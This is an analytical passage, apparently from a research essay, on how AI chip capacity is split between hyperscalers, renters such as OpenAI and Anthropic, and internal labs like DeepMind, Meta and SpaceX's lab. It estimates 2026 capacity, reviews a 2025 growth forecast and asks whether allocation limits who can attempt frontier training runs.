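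Neither company could have grown this fast with a single supplier. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e, equal to 62% of the 2.8 million that Microsoft probably had running, including what Microsoft rented. OpenAI spread its contracts across Microsoft and four other clouds, and it has kept adding smaller suppliers. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI contracted in November 2026 for 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years.

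Spreading contracts across suppliers is technically difficult because software written for one kind of chip doesn't automatically run well on another. Anthropic built a system that assigns work among Trainium chips, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs at different clouds. Forlini reports from Anthropic's share-sale filing that this took years of heavy investment. A developer with such a system can use whatever capacity a chip owner has free, so it depends less on each supplier.

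### Contracts and priorities in 2026

Outside developers have signed for far more capacity than they use. Anthropic signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts between October 2025 and early September 2026, according to a count by The Information (summarized in Parekh, 2026). That is more than ten times the capacity it had at the end of 2025. Amazon and Google account for 11 gigawatts of it and Microsoft for about one, so about four-fifths of the new capacity is due to come from three hyperscalers. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026). The site could eventually draw five times as much power as all of OpenAI's computing did in 2025.

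Amazon's AI chips are already shifting toward outside use. When Anthropic expanded its Amazon contract in April 2026, it said it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million early in the year, so Anthropic's share was about 71%, unless Amazon had added many more by April. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 imply a share of 58%.

SpaceX is not a hyperscaler in the usual sense, but it is the clearest case of an owner changing its division. Epoch AI assumes that SpaceX's Colossus data centers served only its own AI lab until May 2026. Anthropic then took Colossus 1, which had 20% of the 1.4 million H100e at the two sites. Google's deal from October covers about 280,000 more H100e, which would raise the outside share to 40%, or to 31% if the sites have grown to the 1.8 million H100e that Epoch AI expects by early 2027. These shares exclude Anthropic's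 part of Colossus 2. SpaceX has still kept enough capacity for its own frontier work. In its share-sale filing, quoted by Willison (2026), it describes training the Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 while renting capacity to Anthropic.

Other owners are now shifting chips toward their own work. Google's chief executive gives frontier research priority for computing, and Microsoft supplies Copilot before Azure customers. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Companies list such risks whether or not they expect them, so the warning isn't evidence that any supplier has done so.

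Cloud customers also may not receive all the capacity they have signed for. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments that either side may be able to end or that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027.

Anthropic is arranging its own data centers, where partners provide the site and power and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. It expects these to make up a growing share of its capacity. If they do, the renters' share of the world's chips could keep rising while the hyperscalers' cloud share stays flat or falls, and the series above will be less useful for estimating how hyperscalers divide their fleets.

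### Capacity at the end of 2026

Neither company has disclosed its capacity for the end of 2026. Epoch AI cited outside forecasts in May of 5 to 6 gigawatts for each. In October, Parekh gave a projection by the newsletter Measured AI of 5 gigawatts for Anthropic. To convert these to H100e, suppose that everything added in 2026 is as efficient as Nvidia's GB200, at about 1,210 H100e per megawatt:

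H100e at end of 2026 = H100e at end of 2025 + megawatts added × 1,210

OpenAI would add 3.1 to 4.1 gigawatts and reach 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e. Anthropic, at 5 gigawatts, would reach 5.5 million. The world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and Epoch AI had earlier expected about threefold growth for 2026. At those rates, the running total would rise from 16 million H100e to between 42 and 48 million. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic would then have 23% to 29% of it, up from 18%.

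OpenAI's spending plans roughly support its figure. It plans to spend $50 billion in 2026. If spending grew steadily from its rate at the end of 2025 to reach that total, OpenAI would be spending about $89 billion a year by December. That would pay for 6 million H100e at $1.70 an hour, or 4.6 million if prices were 30% higher.

Anthropic's figure of 5.5 million H100e by the end of December looks less secure. Its $9.9 billion computing bill for the third quarter would have covered 2.7 million H100e at $1.70 an hour each, or 3.9 million at $1.15. The true number was probably lower, because Anthropic was also buying expensive short-term capacity, which Cape Fear Advisors puts at $5.0 billion in a quarter. To reach 5.5 million, its fleet would have to grow by at least 40% in a few months. That is possible, since its computing bill rose 77% between the second and third quarters, though part of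 that rise came from higher prices.

The 5 gigawatts may also include cooling and other overhead. Parekh describes a Louisiana campus for Anthropic that will draw 330 megawatts to deliver 245 megawatts of usable computing. At that ratio, 5 gigawatts would supply 3.7 gigawatts of computing equipment, or about 4 million H100e. The two companies' combined share would then be 20% to 26%.

### A forecast from April 2025

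Dean forecast in April 2025 that the leading AI company's share of the world's computing power would grow about 1.5-fold a year through 2027. The world total would grow 2.25-fold a year, so the leader's computing power would grow about 3.4-fold a year (1.5 × 2.25). Dean assumed for illustration that OpenAI would stay in the lead and that its share would rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027.

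The first year's outcome, measured against all chips sold, was:

| | Forecast per year | Estimated outcome in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World's stock | 2.25-fold | about 3-fold |
| Leading company's share | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold (OpenAI, from 5.8% to 8.7%) |
| Leading company's computing power | 3.4-fold | 4.5-fold |

Dean predicted the share almost exactly but underestimated how fast everything would grow. For the world's stock, part of that error comes from a higher starting estimate. Dean put the stock at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's figures imply 6.7 million. Dean's forecast of 18 million a year later was close to Epoch AI's 20 million.

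The match on share is weaker than it looks because it depends on converting OpenAI's power to chips. Epoch AI's spending estimates would put the growth in OpenAI's share at only 1.1-fold. To stay on Dean's path in the second year, OpenAI would need about 16% of the world's running chips at the end of 2026. The forecasts above range from 11% to 16%.

Dean's forecast for Google looks less accurate. Dean expected Google to devote 90% of its computing power to developing advanced AI by the end of 2027, up from about 30% in 2024. Google DeepMind probably had a little under half of Google's computing power at the end of 2025. More than a fifth of new TPUs through 2027 are reportedly promised to Anthropic, so Google could hardly reach 90% unless it sold most of those chips outright and they left its fleet.

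### How soon the renters could run out of room

OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the world's chip stock only by taking a larger share of it, and that has a limit. Epoch AI illustrates this with two companies that start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's stock triples. Their share grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The formula gives 40% after about two and a half years and more than 80% after five. It passes 100% soon after that, so the two companies must slow to the world's rate before then.

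The result is very sensitive to the gap between the two growth rates, as other plausible values show.

| Renters' growth per year | World's growth per year | Years from 20% to 40% | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 3-fold | 7.3 | 14.5 |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The top row uses the 2025 growth that the spending estimates imply, and the bottom row is close to what the main estimates imply. The evidence for 2025 is therefore consistent with running out of room either in 2028 or around 2040.

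The practical limit on OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's chips is also well below 100%, because other customers hold long contracts and Google and Meta need chips for search, ads and their own labs. If the limit were half, the two companies would reach it in a little over three years in Epoch AI's example. Epoch AI adds that room to grow would run out sooner if the four or five largest developers all grew at this pace. The five largest already had about 38% of running chips at the end of 2025.

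The companies' plans suggest they may slow down before reaching the limit. In spring 2026, OpenAI expected to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 and 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*. If it had 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, it would have to grow 36% a year to reach 30 three years later. If chips kept delivering about a third more computing per watt each year, OpenAI's computing power would grow 1.8-fold a year. That is well below the world's current 2.6-fold, so OpenAI's share would fall unless the world's growth slowed too.

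Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI's projected spending through 2030 rose 43% between February and July, although the later figure may cover more kinds of infrastructure.

If the two companies used up this room to grow and still wanted to quadruple their computing power every year, the whole industry's output of computing power would have to quadruple annually too. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective a year, so spending would have to roughly triple annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and more than $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. Otherwise, the leading developers' computing power would grow more slowly, though new chips would still add to it each year even if spending stayed flat.

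## Why the division affects who can train a frontier model

A lab can belong to a company with millions of AI chips and still have too few to train a frontier model. The argument that the division of chips limits who can train one has three premises:

1. Training a frontier model takes a large block of connected chips for months, and the experiments that come before it take many more.
2. An owner can't take back chips that it has promised to a customer until the contract ends.
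3. New data centers take two to three years to plan and build.

If all three are true, then for the next year or two a lab can train only what its present allocation allows, no matter how many chips its parent owns. Anthropic similarly told investors in its share-sale filing, quoted by Forlini, that its ability to train frontier models "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute".

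The chips used to train a frontier model have to be connected because they all work on the same model. They combine their results after every step, and the fast chips wait for the slow ones, so many small clusters in different places can't easily replace a large cluster.

The second premise leaves out the chips that a company uses for its own products. Google could move chips from advertising to DeepMind without breaking any contract, but it would lose advertising revenue. That kind of loss matters a great deal at Meta.

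### How many chips a frontier lab needs

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. That is 86 million to 396 million chip-hours, or roughly $170 million to $790 million at $2 per chip-hour. Meta used 32,000 H100s for Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest training run it disclosed in 2025.

The largest runs have probably grown a great deal since then. In May 2026 SpaceX was training Grok 5 at its Colossus 2 site. Epoch AI estimates that the site had about 220,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs by April, or around 556,000 H100e, though the run may have used only some of them. Anthropic expects that training a single frontier model will soon take gigawatts of power. It made this forecast while arguing that the United States should build data centers quickly, so it had a reason to choose a high number. One gigawatt of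 GB200s provides about 1.2 million H100e, as much as Anthropic had for all purposes at the end of 2025.

The number fits the longer trend. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used for the largest language-model training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, though it has little data on such runs after early 2025. At fourfold growth, a run as long as GPT-4.5's would have needed 640,000 to 1.6 million H100e by mid-2026. But not every model follows the trend. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than it did to train GPT-4.5.

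A lab also needs chips for experiments and for its users. The table shows how OpenAI and Anthropic divided their spending on computing.

| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving users | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
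| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than a third | more than half |

Some of these figures are estimates. OpenAI's $5 billion includes $2 billion for research, which Epoch AI estimated from a $1 billion accounting charge by assuming that OpenAI spread the cost over two years. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI started from reports of $4.5 billion in revenue and a 40% gross margin, which leaves $2.7 billion for running the models. The last row comes from Downing.

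Multiplying OpenAI's fleet at the end of each year by the share used for research gives about 284,000 H100e for research in 2024 and 870,000 in 2025. The research fleet roughly tripled, while the chips serving users grew almost ninefold, from 100,000 to 870,000 H100e. OpenAI has no cloud customers, but its users compete with its researchers for chips in much the same way.

Labs also divide their research chips among several uses. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in one week of July, research driven by AI took about 12% of Anthropic's research computing and safety work took 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes computing allocation as one of three measures the public should be able to follow. If other labs published their allocations, outsiders would no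 longer have to infer the split from leaked budgets.

### A final run takes a small part of the budget

One objection is that a lab could lose many of its chips and still train its next model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three developers' spending on final training runs with their total spending on computing for research and development. Final runs took 9.6% of that total at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies.

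But a yearly budget doesn't show how many chips a run needs at once. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 384,000 a year later. If its fleet grew at a steady rate, it had about 196,000 in the middle of 2024, when it was training GPT-4.5. The run would have used between 20% and 51% of OpenAI's chips. If 74% of the fleet was for research, the run would have used 28% to 69% of the research chips. The share of spending that goes to final runs also understates their share of the computation, because chips are idle more of the time during experiments, as Denain and Wu explain.

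A company behind the frontier can skip some experiments by reading published research or by training on the output of a better model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. MiniMax's high share for final runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and MiniMax's could be as low as 12% if its video models are excluded.

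MiniMax spent only $141 million on research computing in a year, enough to rent about 8,000 H100s year-round at $2 an hour each. A company can evidently build and sell models with a fleet that size. The first premise therefore applies mainly to labs that want to lead.

### Renting more chips, or waiting

The third premise is true of new data centers but not of chips that another company has already installed. In June 2026, Google agreed to rent GPUs from SpaceX, with payments starting in October. *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Google could cancel if SpaceX didn't provide the chips by September 30, with a month's grace. So Google expected a large cluster in about four months. Anthropic got its first SpaceX chips within weeks of signing.

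Renting at short notice is expensive. Google's price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with the $1.70 that OpenAI seems to have paid in late 2025. According to Sacra, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its computing costs fell from 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 in the third, and Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of higher-cost short-term computing, which was half of its bill for the quarter. Few other chip owners have a spare block as large as SpaceX's.

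Waiting for a contract to end is even less useful. Anthropic's contract with Google lasts until July 2033. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a block of chips big enough for one today will, in two years, be a sixteenth of what a lab needs.

But Google doesn't have to wait for old chips, because it keeps buying new ones. In 2025 it bought about 73% of the computing power it owned at the end of that year. A firm growing this fast can double its lab's allocation without taking chips from other users. The way Google divides its next delivery of chips limits DeepMind, and long contracts matter mostly because they cover part of that delivery too.

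### Whether a lab could use the chips that customers rent

Even if Google could take back every chip it rents out, DeepMind might not be able to use them for a large training run. Some would be in small groups spread across many regions to give nearby customers quick responses. Others would be Nvidia GPUs, and DeepMind would have to adapt software that it wrote mainly for TPUs.

Rented chips may be too scattered across sites for small customers to train a frontier model, but this is less of a problem for the largest customers. Amazon's Indiana campus had around 670,000 H100 equivalents in one place by mid-2026, and Colossus 1 has about 276,000. AI developers' contracts cover sites suited to training because these customers train their own models.

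A lab can also use scattered chips indirectly, by moving other work onto them. Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, said the Colossus chips would serve its customers. If Anthropic moves that work to SpaceX, it can keep more of its chips at Amazon and Google for research. Google may be doing something similar. A Google Cloud spokesperson said Google's own deal with SpaceX would help it meet demand, so the rented Nvidia chips may serve cloud customers and leave more TPUs for DeepMind.

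A lab needs one large connected block of chips for its final training run, and it can free that block by moving the rest of its work to almost any other chips. The argument therefore holds even if the chips aren't interchangeable.

### Money, talent and methods

Most companies would run out of money before they ran out of chips to use. Using a gigawatt of GB200s for four months would cost about $6 billion at $1.70 per H100e-hour, or $16 billion at the price Google pays SpaceX. The start-up Reflection AI is renting chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month. If it pays the same rate as Google, it gets about 46,000 H100e, which is enough for a training run at the lower end of the estimates for GPT-4.5 but far too few for a gigawatt run.

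Anthropic, one of the leading labs, was paying high prices for short-term capacity in 2026, which suggests that chips limited it more than money did. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. That would pay for more than three years of computing at its third-quarter rate of spending. Money could limit Anthropic later, because its commitments are about six times its cash.

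A lab's supply of chips can also affect whether it attracts and keeps researchers. Meta spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of Scale AI, a data company, and Mark Zuckerberg promised Meta's AI lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher". He evidently thought that chips would help to attract researchers. Andrew Dai decided to leave Google partly because there were too few chips. A company that allocates few chips to its own lab may therefore lose the people who could have made the best use of them.

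Better methods can reduce the number of chips needed for a given result, and GPT-5 is evidence that a developer can improve its models without a larger training run. That weakens the first premise, at least for one generation of models. More chips are still an advantage, since a lab can usually apply a better method at a larger scale. Epoch AI argues that by the time of GPT-5, OpenAI's computing capacity had grown relative to the size of its training runs, which left room for much larger ones.

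### Google owned more, but DeepMind had about as much as OpenAI

At the end of 2025, Google owned almost three times as much computing power as OpenAI rented, but DeepMind had slightly less than OpenAI by Epoch AI's central estimates. These figures imply that about two-thirds of Google's computing power went to other parts of the company or to cloud customers.

| | H100e |
|---|---|
| Google's owned fleet | 4.98 million |
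| Not yet running | −1.56 million |
| Outside customers and other cloud work | −1.11 million |
| Google's other internal uses | −0.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | about 1.58 million |
| OpenAI, for comparison | 1.74 million |

Google's case suggests that chip ownership is a poor guide to what a lab can use, but it gives less support to the idea that customers are the reason. Outside customers and other cloud work account for only a third of the gap between Google's fleet and DeepMind's, while chips that were not yet running account for nearly half.

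Still, if Google had given DeepMind that third as well, all 1.11 million H100e, the lab would have had about 2.7 million, or 55% more than OpenAI. The two labs' research fleets were probably also close in size. Either could have run GPT-4.5's training several times at once, so at that date the division affected how much each lab could try, not whether it could compete.

### Meta had no cloud customers, but its lab got about half

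Meta is a useful test because it ran no cloud business in 2025, so it was free to give its lab every chip. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs got 52% of the 1.72 million H100e that Meta had running at the end of the year, with a 90% interval of 33% to 81%. Rented capacity brought the lab's total to just under 1 million. Meta used most of its other 830,000 H100e to choose which posts and ads to show.

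The 52% is partly a guess because it relies partly on SemiAnalysis's modeled estimate that roughly half of the computing power Meta added in 2025 went to the lab.

Meta had a strong reason not to move its other chips to the lab. Its advertising business brings in more than $200 billion a year. If its recommendation systems raised that revenue by only 10%, they would add $20 billion a year, or about $2.75 per H100e-hour. Meta could rent chips for about $1.34 an hour at the time, so it made more sense to rent more chips for the lab than to take them from advertising.

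In 2025 Meta reportedly signed cloud contracts worth $7 billion to $8 billion a year. That estimate includes an unconfirmed Oracle deal and assumes it lasts six years. At $1.34 per H100-equivalent hour, $7.5 billion would rent the equivalent of about 640,000 H100s for a year and increase the capacity of Meta's lab by almost two-thirds, though little of the contracted capacity was available by the end of 2025.

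Fleet growth mattered more than the split at Meta, too. Epoch AI estimates that the lab's predecessor had 248,000 H100e at the end of 2024, when it got about 45% of Meta's running chips. At the same share, the lab would have had about 774,000 a year later. Fleet growth explains about 70% of the increase, and the higher share and rented chips explain the rest.

### SpaceX rented out chips and kept training

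SpaceX had no large cloud customers before May 2026, when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. It then agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. These two deals and a third with Reflection AI come to about $28 billion a year.

The size of Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 is unknown, but the price allows a rough estimate. If Anthropic pays as much per H100e as Google does, $1.25 billion a month would rent about 380,000 H100e. Colossus 1 provides 276,000 of them, which would leave around 100,000 at Colossus 2. If Anthropic pays $3 an hour per H100e, the total would be about 570,000, with almost 300,000 at Colossus 2.

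Epoch AI expects the two sites to have about 2.1 million H100e by early 2027, including 1.8 million at Colossus 2. The three rentals would leave SpaceX's own lab with 1.2 to 1.4 million, about twice what it had at the end of 2025. SpaceX was building so quickly that it could rent out a large part of its fleet and still expand its research.

The SpaceX contracts are also much easier to leave than the hyperscalers' contracts with Anthropic. The original terms of SpaceX's Anthropic deal, quoted by Willison, let either side end it on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX still has that right, it could take back Colossus 1 for its own lab within months. Google can leave its SpaceX deal on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). The second premise is therefore much weaker for SpaceX than for Google or Amazon, whose contracts with Anthropic run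 into the 2030s.

So far the customers seem to want more chips. In November 2026, Elon Musk said Google was interested in renting more capacity from SpaceX, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026). Musk has a reason to make demand for SpaceX's chips look strong.

### Who can attempt a frontier run, and who trains the best model

The cases suggest a narrower conclusion than the original argument. A lab's allocation determines whether it can attempt a frontier run, but growth and renting can change that allocation within months. A simple formula gives the largest run a lab can attempt:

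largest block for one run = lab's chips × research share × part of the research chips that one run can tie up

Suppose a lab uses half of its chips for research and is willing to use half of those for one training run, a share near the middle of the range for GPT-4.5. The run can then use a quarter of the lab's chips. The table applies this fraction to forecasts for the end of 2026. The DeepMind figures assume that Google has 10 million H100e running, which would keep its share of the world's running chips at about its 2025 level, and that DeepMind gets between 32% and 67% of Google's running chips.

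| Lab | Possible capacity (H100e) | A quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5.5 to 6.7 million | 1.4 to 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 4 to 5.5 million | 1.0 to 1.4 million |
| Google DeepMind | 3.2 to 6.7 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| SpaceX's lab, early 2027 | 1.2 to 1.4 million | 0.3 million |

All four labs could repeat GPT-4.5's training run several times over. A gigawatt run would be harder because it needs about 1.2 million H100e. OpenAI could do one, and Anthropic might be able to. DeepMind would need about 48% of Google's running chips, so whether it could do one depends on how Google divides its fleet. SpaceX's lab would have to use nearly all of its chips, which would be easier for SpaceX than for OpenAI because SpaceX probably has far fewer users to serve.

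The number of chips a developer has is a much poorer guide to whether its model will be the best. Epoch AI describes the five developers with the most computing power as "not necessarily the leaders in model quality". In May 2026 it judged DeepMind to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic at agentic coding, in which a model carries out long programming tasks, even though DeepMind probably had more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025. By late 2024, Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier training, about 15% of all its AI computing power at the time. It trained Llama 4 Behemoth on a third as many chips and never released the model.

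Anthropic succeeded commercially before it had most of its chips. At the end of 2025 it had about two-thirds as much computing power as OpenAI, yet by April 2026 it had overtaken OpenAI in US business spending on AI. It then used its growing revenue to rent more computing power. Its computing bill rose by more than 75% in the third quarter of 2026, but Mowshowitz describes that quarter as a weak period for the quality of its models compared with competitors'.
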